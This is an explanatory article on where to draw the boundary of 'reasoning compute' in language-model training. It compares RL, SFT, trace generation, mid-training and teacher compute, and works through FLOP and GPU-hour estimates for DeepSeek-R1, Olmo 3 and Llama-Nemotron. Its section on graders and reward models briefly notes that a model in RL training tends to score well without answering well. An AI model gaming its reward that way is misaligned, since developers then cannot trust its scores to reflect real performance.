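# What counts as reasoning compute in the training of language models

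## Training stages, units of compute and the question

A language model is a program that reads text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the very large set of numbers used in this computation. A reasoning model is a language model that generates intermediate working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 made reasoning models well known in 2024. Developers have since used increasing amounts of computation to teach models to reason, and people who forecast AI progress want to know how much. This amount is usually called reasoning compute, but the term has no agreed definition, mainly because several stages of training contribute to reasoning and most of them also teach other things.

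### From raw text to a base model

Most developers do not publish the details of training. The Allen Institute for AI did so with *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), releasing the data and the intermediate versions of a family of models, the larger of which has 32 billion parameters.

The first stage, pretraining, trains the model on a large amount of text. For the larger Olmo 3 model, this was 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and similar material. At each position, the model predicts the next token. The training program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a mathematics problem, it may continue with a solution, or with a second problem, as a textbook page would.

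Mid-training keeps the pretraining procedure but changes the data. *ReMiT* (2026) describes two shifts that usually go together. The text moves from general web pages towards code, science and reasoning material, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, falls to nearly zero. For Olmo 3, the mid-training mix held 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining amount, and Ettinger and colleagues included reasoning traces to prepare the model for later training. The result is still a base model, but it is better at mathematics and code. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term "mid-training", on hearsay, to a mid-2024 OpenAI job description. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) finds no standard definition and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training.

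### One problem, taught twice

Post-training is all training done after the base model. Its two main stages for reasoning are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). The difference between them is easiest to see on a single problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its first widely used reasoning model, includes one from its fine-tuning data.

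The n positive numbers a₁, a₂, …, aₙ add up to 17, and Sₙ is the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2k−1)² + aₖ²) for k from 1 to n. Sₙ is a whole number for exactly one n. What is that n?

A short solution is to treat each term as the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs 2k−1 and aₖ. Laid end to end, the hypotenuses form a path that goes 17 across and 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n−1) = n² up. The shortest such path is a straight line, so Sₙ = √(n⁴ + 289). If this equals a whole number m, then (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289. Since 289 is 17 squared, the only factors that work are 1 and 289, which gives n² = 144 and n = 12.

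The trace in DeepSeek's data has more steps. It starts with the triangles, switches to calculus and reaches the same formula. After the line "Wait, that seems too simplified", it rechecks the earlier steps, factors 289, and checks that n = 12 gives a whole number, 145.

In SFT, the model receives the problem together with this trace and the written-up solution. For each token of the response, training raises the probability of exactly that token, given the problem and the tokens before it. Pretraining works the same way, except that in SFT developers commonly leave the question's tokens out of the score. Even if the model was inclined to finish the problem with triangles, training pushes it to reproduce the trace's calculus and its expressions of doubt. The procedure also doesn't check that 12 is right. DeepSeek did its checking beforehand. It had an earlier version of the model, already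 through one round of RL, generate several responses to each problem, and kept only correct ones. The full set had about 800,000 examples, nearly half of them mathematics examples that averaged about 6,100 tokens each. After two or three passes through such data, the model produces long, self-correcting traces.

Now suppose the same problem turns up in RL. This time the model gets no trace to copy. The training program holds only the problem and the reference answer, 12. DeepSeek's procedure had the model generate 16 complete attempts, or rollouts, at each problem, and a simple rule compared each final answer with the reference. Say that four attempts end in 12 and twelve do not. Leaving aside a separate reward for correct formatting, the four score 1 and the rest 0, so the group's mean is 0.25 and its standard deviation about 0.43. DeepSeek's algorithm turns each score into an "advantage"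 by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation:

- each correct attempt: (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ +1.7
- each wrong attempt: (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ −0.6

Training then makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these numbers. A correct attempt that uses triangles gets the same score as one that uses calculus. A lucky guess gets that score too, because the objective, as *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) puts it, reinforces any trace that leads to a correct answer. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Ettinger and colleagues remove such groups from their RL batches.

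RL therefore depends on the stages before it, because a model that never reaches 12 gives RL nothing to reinforce. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that a model with random parameters would almost never earn a reward, which is why developers always start RL from a pretrained model. SFT, by contrast, is optional, as DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero, an experimental model that went straight from the base model to RL. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. That is a large gain, but the base model was already solving about one problem in six before any RL.

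The order of stages varies in practice. Ettinger and colleagues put preference tuning, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, between SFT and RL. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each field, first by SFT and then by RL. It then trained a single model by on-policy distillation, in which the model generates text and learns to match the experts' token probabilities on that text. A few months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) called SFT, then RL, then on-policy distillation the standard paradigm. The term post-training is also in some dispute. Nathan Lambert, a core contributor to Olmo 3, wrote in the newsletter Interconnects (2025) that he would not call the RL behind o1 post-training, because of the scale of that RL.

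### FLOP, GPU-hours and the factor of six

Compute is commonly measured in FLOP or GPU-hours. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on real-valued numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, the kind of chip on which most training runs, so GPU-hours measure the chip time a developer had to pay for rather than the amount of arithmetic done.

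For FLOP there is a rule of thumb. Training costs about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives an early version of this calculation. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. Generating text requires only this forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the prediction error would change with each parameter and with the inputs to each layer. The second result is needed to adjust the layer below. Each of these two calculations takes as much compute as the forward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* works through the derivation one matrix at a time and gets 2 FLOP forward plus 4 backward.

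The rule counts only active parameters because many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. The rule also leaves out attention, the operation that lets each token draw on earlier ones. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer, so the rule somewhat underestimates the compute for models that generate very long traces.

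For the pretraining of the larger Olmo 3 model the sum is short, because all 32 billion of its parameters are active:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Ettinger and colleagues also report the machine time. The run took 9.5 days on 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips and then 35 days on 1,024 of them, or about 977,000 GPU-hours. Dividing the run's total FLOP by this time gives roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per chip per second. An H100 can in principle do about 10¹⁵, so the utilisation, the fraction of possible arithmetic that the chips did, was about 30% over the whole run. The team measured 41% while training was running, but the total time also includes restarts after crashes and other delays.

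Converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires assuming a utilisation rate when the developer doesn't give one. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the research group's database of AI models, puts it at 30 to 50% for large training runs and recommends counting operations directly wherever the details allow. RL is harder to convert because much of its machine time goes into generating rollouts, and chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% for pretraining and SFT but only 5 to 20% for RL, or as low as 1 to 10% in the article's appendix. A GPU-hour of RL therefore performs fewer operations than a GPU-hour of pretraining, so RL's share of a model's training is larger in GPU-hours than in FLOP.

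### What to count

Josh You faced the problem of defining reasoning training in a May 2025 essay for Epoch AI on how far it could scale. He began by separating pretraining from the RL stage that follows it in reasoning models, and he called the RL stage "reasoning training."

The models he went on to examine did not fit the line very well. He had an estimate of about 6 × 10²³ FLOP of RL for DeepSeek-R1, a fifth of the compute used to pretrain its base model. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning he calculated less than 10²⁰ FLOP, several thousand times less than for R1 and under 0.01% of pretraining compute. Yet Phi-4-reasoning had impressive benchmark scores too. This seemed to be largely because Microsoft had first fine-tuned the model on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, a stage he had left out. He conceded that SFT "can play a major role" and that this made it ambiguous what should count as reasoning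 compute. He kept the focus on RL because he thought it was probably the main source of improvement in the most advanced models, though he added that he was not too sure. *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, The Decoder's news report on the essay, also noted that reasoning training has no precise definition and that it is not always clear what the estimates include.

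Later in 2025, Epoch AI published a second essay, jointly with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, on whether laws should keep using training compute to identify powerful models. It says reasoning training typically involves "multi-stage pipelines" combining SFT and RL. The essay doesn't mention a change of definition, and none may have been intended. But the fine-tuning of Phi-4-reasoning on o3-mini's traces counts as reasoning training only under the second definition.

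The second seems closer to how developers build these models, but it is harder to apply because its boundaries are less clear than those of RL, which has a definite first and last step. About 200,000 of the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's fine-tuning set were unrelated to reasoning, and it isn't obvious whether to count them. Generating the traces also took compute, which the joint essay lists under synthetic data, separate from both pretraining and post-training.

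The joint essay also says that reasoning training compute had been growing about tenfold every three to five months. This is the same rate that You had derived from an OpenAI chart, which showed o3 with ten times the training compute of o1, a model released about four months before it. He took the chart to show reasoning training, by which he meant RL, but acknowledged that nobody outside OpenAI knew how the company measured it. The joint essay gives this rate alongside a broader definition that also counts SFT, and the rate may not hold under that definition. If a developer multiplies RL compute by ten and leaves SFT compute unchanged, the total grows by less than a factor of ten.

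Where one draws the line between reasoning training and other training makes little difference to a model's total compute, because Epoch AI's totals add pretraining and post-training together. Forecasters need a separate figure for reasoning training to judge how much room it has left to grow. While it is a small fraction of a developer's spending, the developer can increase it tenfold with little effect on the total. Once it makes up most of the spending, it can grow only as fast as the total. Josh You therefore expected a slowdown once reasoning training caught up with the largest training runs, which exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP at the time. DeepSeek-R1's RL used 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which left room for growth by a factor of at least 170.

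The factor shrinks as more is added to the smaller number. The narrowest count includes only RL. The obvious first addition is SFT on traces, followed by the compute that generated the traces, mid-training on reasoning text and, for a model like Phi-4-reasoning, perhaps the reasoning training of the model it was trained to imitate. This makes five possible counts.

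## Five possible boundaries, applied to two models

The counts are nested. Each one on this list includes everything in the one above it and adds one more item:

- RL-only count: the compute of the RL stage alone.
- RL-plus-SFT count: adds the compute of SFT on reasoning traces.
- Count with trace generation: adds the compute that went into writing and filtering the traces.
- Count with mid-training: adds mid-training aimed at reasoning.
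- Count with the teacher: adds the reasoning training of any separate model that wrote the traces.

The word "teacher" comes from distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher).

### Two invented models

Few developers publish enough to work out all five counts for a real model, so it is easier to compare the counts on invented models. Suppose models A and B start from the same base model, which has 40 billion active parameters. Pretraining it on 15 trillion tokens took 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Mid-training on another trillion tokens, chosen to help with reasoning, took 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

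Model A then goes through SFT and RL. Its SFT data consists of 1 million traces of 10,000 tokens each. Training on them twice processes 20 billion tokens and takes 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. An earlier checkpoint of A (a version saved partway through training) generated the traces, producing four drafts for each one the developer kept. Generating these 40 billion tokens of drafts took 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. During RL, A generates 500 billion tokens. Generating and training on them takes 8 FLOP per parameter per token, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP in total.

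Model B has no RL. Its developer fine-tunes it on traces that the finished model A generates. The number of traces, their length and the number of discarded drafts are the same as for A's SFT. Since A and B are the same size, B's SFT and trace generation take exactly as much compute as A's did.

| Count | Model A (FLOP) | Model B (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| RL-only | 1.6 × 10²³ | 0 |
| RL-plus-SFT | 1.65 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²¹ |
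| With trace generation | 1.68 × 10²³ | 8.0 × 10²¹ |
| With mid-training | 4.08 × 10²³ | 2.48 × 10²³ |
| With the teacher | 4.08 × 10²³ | 4.16 × 10²³ |

A's total stays the same in the last row because an earlier version of A wrote its traces, so there is no separate teacher to add. B's total rises by 1.68 × 10²³, the combined compute of A's SFT, trace generation and RL. This increase excludes A's mid-training, which B's total already includes because the two models share a base. If A had come from a different base with equally long mid-training, B's total would be 6.56 × 10²³.

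B's SFT took only 3% as much compute as A's RL and about 0.13% as much as pretraining. But the training that made A good enough to write B's traces took 35 times as much compute as B's SFT. B's total exceeds A's only in the last row, where that training is included.

### Where to stop

The RL-only count is attractive mainly because its boundaries are clear. Outsiders can also sometimes estimate the size of an RL run from a single disclosure. Nvidia reported that the reasoning RL stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 H100 hours. In Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, Josh You assumed 30% utilisation and estimated that this was 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the pretraining compute of the Llama model Nvidia started from. The RL-only count would work well enough for model A, because RL makes up 95% of the count that includes trace generation. For model B it gives zero, which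 is hard to defend because the developer trained B on 20 billion tokens of reasoning.

It can also miss work done in RL itself. A simple rule can check whether an answer is 12, but it can't grade an essay, so developers also train reward models, separate models that score the rollouts. Epoch AI's joint essay with the Google DeepMind writers says this can involve generating millions of responses and then training on them. A's 8 FLOP per parameter per token covers none of that work, and it isn't obvious which of the five counts should include it.

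Adding SFT makes B's count nonzero. The count still includes only training that changes the model's own parameters, for which the developer has logs no matter who wrote the traces. Researchers who compare training methods often use this boundary too. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026), a paper on on-policy distillation, reports 16.4 GPU-hours for one method, Prep-OPD, and 36.9 for another, FastOPD. These figures cover only the student's training, and the paper explicitly excludes the teacher's RL.

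The same practice gives 1.65 × 10²³ FLOP for A and 4.8 × 10²¹ for B. B's SFT took little compute because A's developer had already done the RL. If the two models performed about equally well, a reader comparing only these figures could wrongly conclude that B's developer had found a way to teach reasoning with 3% of the compute. The choice of which fine-tuning examples to count also affects B's figure more. If a quarter of them had nothing to do with reasoning, as in DeepSeek's set, leaving them out would lower A's figure by less than 1% and B's by a quarter.

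The next candidate is the compute that went into writing the traces. Its size relative to SFT depends mostly on how large the teacher is:

trace generation ÷ SFT = (2 × teacher parameters × drafts per trace kept) ÷ (6 × student parameters × passes over the data)

For B, the ratio is two thirds with a teacher of its own size, four drafts and two passes. With a teacher ten times as large, it would be almost seven. If filtering required a model as large as A to read every draft, it would take another 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, as much as writing the drafts.

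Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, measured the electricity used by such a process. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote responses to instructions, mathematics problems and coding tasks, and students of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters were then trained on them. Everything ran on one H100. Generating the responses took 10.6 kWh. SFT took 5.35 kWh for the smallest student, 16.6 kWh for the middle one and 28.65 kWh for the largest. Generation therefore used about twice as much energy as SFT for the smallest student, but a little over a third as much for the largest.

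A developer can reuse the same traces to train several models. If ten models learn from one set, it seems wrong to count all the compute used to generate it toward each of them, but there is no obvious rule for dividing it. Lambert and Luccioni compared students trained on a teacher's responses with students trained on the responses already in the datasets. For a single 7-billion-parameter student, distillation used more energy overall, 28.25 kWh against 19.5 kWh, but the student's own training took 1.85 kWh less because it converged sooner. After about six students, these savings would offset the energy used to generate the teacher's responses. The distilled student also performed worse, scoring 0.79 against 0.90 for the ordinary one, on a scale where the teacher scores 1. Lambert and Luccioni recommend reporting the student's energy and the whole pipeline's energy separately, and stating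 the assumption about reuse.

Their comparison also has a boundary problem. The ordinary students supposedly had no teacher, but some of their mathematics data came from OpenR1-Math-220k, a public dataset of solutions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. Neither total includes the energy R1 used to write them. A strict count that covers trace generation would include that energy, though a researcher who downloads a public dataset may have no way to find out how much was used.

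*When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), a paper about working out which person or place a name refers to, uses a formula with roughly the same boundary. The formula adds 6 FLOP per student parameter for every training token, 2 per teacher parameter for every token the teacher scores, and 2 per student parameter for every token the student generates. It includes the compute for running the teacher but not for training it.

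Mid-training is a much larger addition, making up 59% of A's total and 97% of B's in the fourth row of the table. The reason to include it is that a model may learn a good deal of reasoning before any stage its developer calls reasoning training. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* gives a possible example. The non-reasoning version of Grok-3 did well on the 2025 AIME, which suggests that its developer, xAI, had trained it on the outputs of reasoning models. This is only an inference from a score, and it doesn't show at which stage the training happened.

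Mid-training is hard to count because it teaches other things besides reasoning. The example assumes that all trillion tokens were aimed at reasoning. If only a third of them were, the totals would be 2.48 × 10²³ for A and 8.8 × 10²² for B, and A's would be almost three times B's instead of 1.6 times. One person's judgement about what a dataset is for would then affect the totals far more than any uncertainty about SFT. Some of the mid-training text may also have been generated by a model. If a model with 40 billion active parameters generated a tenth of it, that would take 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, the same as B's SFT and trace generation combined. The joint essay puts the compute for generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 at about 25% of its pretraining budget, though it calls this a relatively extreme case.

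### Whether to charge the student for the teacher

The argument for the count with the teacher is that B could not have learned from A's traces if nobody had trained A. The joint essay makes a similar argument about distillation in general. It lists three sources of compute (training the student, training the teacher and running the teacher) and criticizes current policies for typically counting only the first, although the teacher largely determines what the student can learn. One of its examples is DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% as much training compute. Someone who looked only at the compute used to train DistilBERT itself would badly underestimate its capabilities.

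However, A's developer may have trained A to sell it, and would have done so whether or not B existed. In that case B's developer caused no extra RL. In practice, a developer who uses a competitor's model as the teacher also usually won't know how much compute went into it, and that teacher may itself have been trained using another teacher model.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, treat the matter as a choice to make openly. Their formula for the compute of distillation is:

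FLOP ≈ 3 × F(student) × D(student) + F(teacher) × [a × D(student) + b × 3 × D(teacher)]

Here F is the compute of one forward pass per token, and D is the number of tokens each model trains on. The factor of 3 accounts for the backward pass in training. Setting a to 1 includes the compute of running the teacher to produce targets for the student, and setting b to 1 includes the compute of training the teacher. If the teacher already exists and its outputs are stored, both can be 0. If the developer trains a teacher only for one student, both should be 1.

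"Distillation Scaling Laws" compares distillation with ordinary pretraining at equal compute, using models of up to 12.6 billion parameters. When the comparison left out the compute used to train the teacher, distillation did better up to a certain budget, which was higher for larger students. When it included that compute, ordinary pretraining always did better. The students were pretrained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, so the results don't carry over directly to training on reasoning traces. But they do show that which method does better can depend on whether the teacher's training compute is counted.

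Busbridge and colleagues also allow a and b to be fractions, which suggests a compromise for model B. Let s be the share of A's reasoning training that we charge to B. Then B's total is

2.48 × 10²³ + s × 1.68 × 10²³

and it exceeds A's total of 4.08 × 10²³ only if s is above 0.95. If A taught two models and we split the cost equally, B's total would be 3.32 × 10²³, well below A's. So the reversal in the last row of the table is real but fragile. It depends on charging B for practically all of A's reasoning training, as though A had no other use.

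### All development compute

None of the five counts includes failed runs, small-scale experiments or models that a developer trains but never releases. The widest possible boundary would include all of these.

Denain and Wu estimated how much more companies spend on research and development (R&D) compute than on final training runs, meaning the pretraining and post-training of the models they release. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. For OpenAI, Denain and Wu used an earlier Epoch AI estimate of $5 billion for 2024. To get the cost of the final runs, they took the training compute of models released about three months after each spending period, to allow for the delay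 before release. They converted that compute to dollars at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour.

Final runs came to 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The error bars are wide, and MiniMax's figure depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Without them it would be 12.2%, which is too low because the total still includes spending on other Hailuo research. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because they keep chips busier than experiments do. Even so, the error would have to be very large for final runs to make up most of R&D compute.

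The study doesn't separate reasoning from other development. If final runs made up the same share of reasoning development as they do of all development, the total cost would be between four and ten times that of the final reasoning training. But there is little reason to expect the shares to match. In his 2025 essay, You suggested that developing a reasoning model might cost far more than the main training run, because developers may need many parallel experiments to find which problems and reward models work. He had no figures for this, even from the more open developers, and he expected the gap to narrow as the methods matured.

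One could also estimate development compute separately for each idea. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the FLOP used to develop each of 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the FLOP required doubled every year. Doing the same for reasoning would raise the shared-teacher problem again, in a worse form, because any number of developers can use a published idea.

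The widest boundary is also imprecise. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how much of their compute goes to improving capabilities. They count experiments on algorithms and data, data generation and filtering, training, and any internal use of models that supports these. They acknowledge that "it's hard to give a crisp definition" and that there are many edge cases. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes figures on how the company allocates its compute, so outsiders may get better totals.

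### Cost and capability

People use these counts to estimate how much money and hardware reasoning training takes and to predict how capable a model will be. These two purposes are easy to confuse.

A measure of total compute should count each operation once. The wider counts can include shared stages more than once when summed over several models. With the teacher included, A and B sum to 8.24 × 10²³ FLOP, but the two developers' reasoning training, including the shared mid-training, took only 4.16 × 10²³. The sum includes A's SFT, trace generation and RL, and the shared mid-training, twice. The count with trace generation avoids this problem here because A and B share none of the stages in it.

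Cost also depends on chip utilisation. A's mid-training takes 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP and its RL 1.6 × 10²³. If the chips run at 25% utilisation in mid-training and 10% in RL, both within the ranges Denain and Wu assume, mid-training takes about 270,000 GPU-hours on H100s and RL about 440,000. At $2 an hour, mid-training costs roughly $530,000 and RL $890,000, so a developer setting a budget would treat RL as the larger item even though it uses less compute.

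Training compute is hard to use for predicting capability because some FLOP improve it much more than others. The joint essay compares GPT-4o with o1-high, OpenAI's o1 set to think for longer. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Part of the gain comes from the longer thinking, which isn't training compute, so the comparison makes reasoning training look more productive than it is. The comparison also assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which is only a guess.

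Newer figures also suggest that models with similar pretraining losses can differ considerably in capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before RL and so isn't affected by RL. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, Kaplan gives GPT-4o and o1 the same loss, about 0.904, but scores of 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, and scored 130, 133 and 140. These figures don't separate the effect of RL from that of SFT, and a change in method could matter as much as a change in compute.

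If Model B's developer chose the traces well, B might reason nearly as well as A. The RL-only count doesn't reflect this, and the RL-plus-SFT count makes B look far weaker than A. The count that includes the teacher puts B 2% above A. There is no particular reason to expect B to be better than its teacher, but "about as good as A" is a much more sensible guess than the narrower counts would suggest. However, the count that includes the teacher is the worst of the five for adding up costs.

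Compute totals are often published without a stated boundary. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post on what this meant for international limits on compute, cites a separate clarification on Twitter that the figure included RL and other post-training. It is still unclear whether the figure also includes the compute used to generate training data.

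## Counting the reinforcement learning stage

Even the RL-only count, which has clear boundaries, can vary widely because each step involves several operations and researchers don't all count the same ones. A well-known early estimate of DeepSeek-R1's RL compute is about fifty times what DeepSeek's later disclosures imply.

### The cost of one step

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which had RL but no SFT, makes a good example because Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published its settings. In each step the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, which makes 512 rollouts. Suppose a rollout averages 8,000 tokens, roughly the length that R1-Zero reached late in training according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. One step then covers about 4.1 million tokens, and its cost breaks down as follows:

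- Generating the rollouts, at 2 FLOP per token for each of the 37 billion active parameters, takes 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.
- Scoring them with a simple rule takes almost nothing.
- Computing the advantages takes a few dozen operations per question.
- Updating the weights takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 9.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The training program repeats the forward pass, because it needs intermediate results that the generating program doesn't keep, and then runs the backward pass.

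The whole step takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, three quarters of it in the update. DeepSeek generated the rollouts for 16 steps at once and then made 16 updates, but it used each rollout only once, so this doesn't change the total.

This is the 8 FLOP per parameter per token that went into model A's total. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained 63 models with RL and plotted their error rates against compute. They counted only 6 FLOP per parameter per token, with no separate term for generating the rollouts, so their totals are a quarter lower than they would be at 8. This doesn't affect comparisons within the study, because a constant factor moves every curve sideways by the same amount without changing its slope, but it does affect comparisons with other teams' totals.

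Many RL runs also need more than 8. DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, the reference model. Computing the penalty requires running the reference model on every rollout. An older algorithm, PPO, also trains a value model, which predicts the final reward from a partial answer and is usually about as large as the model in training. GRPO doesn't need a value model because it compares each rollout's reward with the average for its group.

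| Operation | FLOP per parameter per token | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Generating a rollout | 2 | Always |
| Reading it with a reference model | 2 | If the algorithm penalises drift |
| Scoring it with a reward model of the same size | 2 | If no rule can check the answer |
| Updating the model | 6 | For rollouts that reach the update |
| Training a value model of the same size | 6 | In PPO |

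The total ranges from 8 to 18, so two runs that generate the same number of tokens with models of the same size can differ in compute by more than a factor of two. The total for R1-Zero was 10, because it had a reference model but no reward model. The figures below use 8 unless otherwise noted, to keep them comparable with other estimates.

### Discarded rollouts, graders and tools

Some rollouts never reach the update, because developers often drop groups in which all the attempts succeed or all fail. A dropped rollout costs 2 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 8. If the developer keeps a share k of the generated tokens, each token that reaches the update costs

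2 ÷ k + 6

Reinforcement learning takes 8 FLOP per parameter for each token the developer trains on if it keeps every rollout, 10 if it keeps half and 14 if it keeps a quarter. An outsider who multiplies the number of updates by the batch size will miss the dropped rollouts.

The number of rollouts to count depends on the method. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) removed uninformative groups and trained on the smaller remaining batch. DAPO, another method, keeps generating rollouts for new questions until the batch is full. Khatri and colleagues also stopped using any question the model answered correctly at least 90% of the time, which avoids generating rollouts that would mostly be wasted. Both of their filters improved the pass rate the model eventually reached, so developers have good reason to use them regardless of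 how they affect the count.

A developer can also filter the questions before RL begins. For Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a model with 253 billion parameters, Nvidia had a smaller model, Llama-Nemotron Super, attempt each question eight times, then removed every question that Super got right at least 75% of the time (*Llama-Nemotron*, 2025). The definition of the RL-only count doesn't specify whether to include these attempts. They are effectively rollouts, but a different model generated them before the first RL step.

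Grading answers against a reference can also require a model. Nvidia used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge whether Ultra's answers matched the references. If the judge had read every rollout in full, it would have added about 7% to the FLOP used for generation and training. It probably read much less, since it only had to compare final answers.

A reward model for helpfulness can take more compute. DeepSeek's had the same architecture as R1, so processing each token took about as much compute as generating one. DeepSeek also had to train the model on 66,000 pairs of responses, each judged four times by its V3 model. It trained a second reward model for safety on another 106,000 examples. For reasoning problems, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models, partly because the model in training tends to find ways to score well without answering well, and partly because retraining the reward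 model takes substantial compute.

Tools and test environments are harder to express in FLOP. To grade a program, the developer runs it against test cases, which is ordinary computing that takes time but involves few of the operations that training totals count. According to the paper's supplement, DeepSeek ran these checks alongside generation so that the chips wouldn't sit idle. Even so, Guo and colleagues explain that slow evaluation kept them from applying RL to software engineering on a large scale. Slow evaluation can therefore leave chips idle or lead a developer to forgo some training, while the FLOP total barely changes.

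### Idle chips

RL's low chip utilisation comes mostly from generation. A chip can process all the tokens of a finished text at once, but it has to generate new text one token at a time and spends much of that time moving parameters in and out of memory.

In most of their runs, Khatri and colleagues used 80 Nvidia GB200 chips, 64 to generate rollouts and 16 to update the model. Generation takes only a quarter of the FLOP, but it occupied 80% of the chips. If both groups were busy the whole time, a generating chip did about a twelfth as much arithmetic as a training chip. The split was more uneven in the largest RL job for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, which used 4,096 chips for rollouts and 768 for updates.

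Better scheduling can reduce the GPU-hours of an RL run without reducing its FLOP. Khatri and colleagues tested PipelineRL, a system in which the chips generating text receive updated weights without having to stop. It reached a given pass rate in fewer GPU-hours, partly because the chips spent less time waiting. A developer that adopts it can do more RL on the same hardware, and the GPU-hours won't reflect the increase.

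### Llama-Nemotron Ultra and the number format

The compute estimate for the RL stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra can double depending on how GPU-hours are converted to FLOP. Josh You's estimate of 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP for its 140,000 H100 hours applied the 30% utilisation to the chips' peak speed for 16-bit numbers, about 10¹⁵ operations per second. But Nvidia used 16-bit numbers only for the updates. It generated the rollouts with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast. As Epoch AI notes, the same 30% of the 8-bit peak, 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, gives 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If the chips had reached 30% in both formats, the true figure would lie between the two estimates.

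The 30% is a bigger problem than the format. It is typical of pretraining, and *Llama-Nemotron* identifies generation as the slowest part of each step. Nvidia also reports a peak generation speed of 32 tokens per second "per GPU per prompt", in its notation. Each step had 72 questions, and the cluster had 72 servers with eight chips each, so the natural reading is that each chip contributed 32 tokens per second to the one question its server was working on. At that speed, 140,000 hours would be enough for at most 16 billion tokens:

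8 × (253 × 10⁹) × (16 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.3 × 10²² FLOP

The figure of 3.3 × 10²² is about a fifth of You's estimate of 1.5 × 10²³. It corresponds to between 6 and 7% of the 16-bit peak, which is within the 5 to 20% that Denain and Wu assume for RL. The reading of Nvidia's unit could be wrong, so the lower figure is not a firm replacement for You's, but the true figure is probably closer to it. Nvidia's mention of more than 90% utilisation doesn't count against this, because it comes from a passage about fitting the model into memory and is very unlikely to refer to arithmetic.

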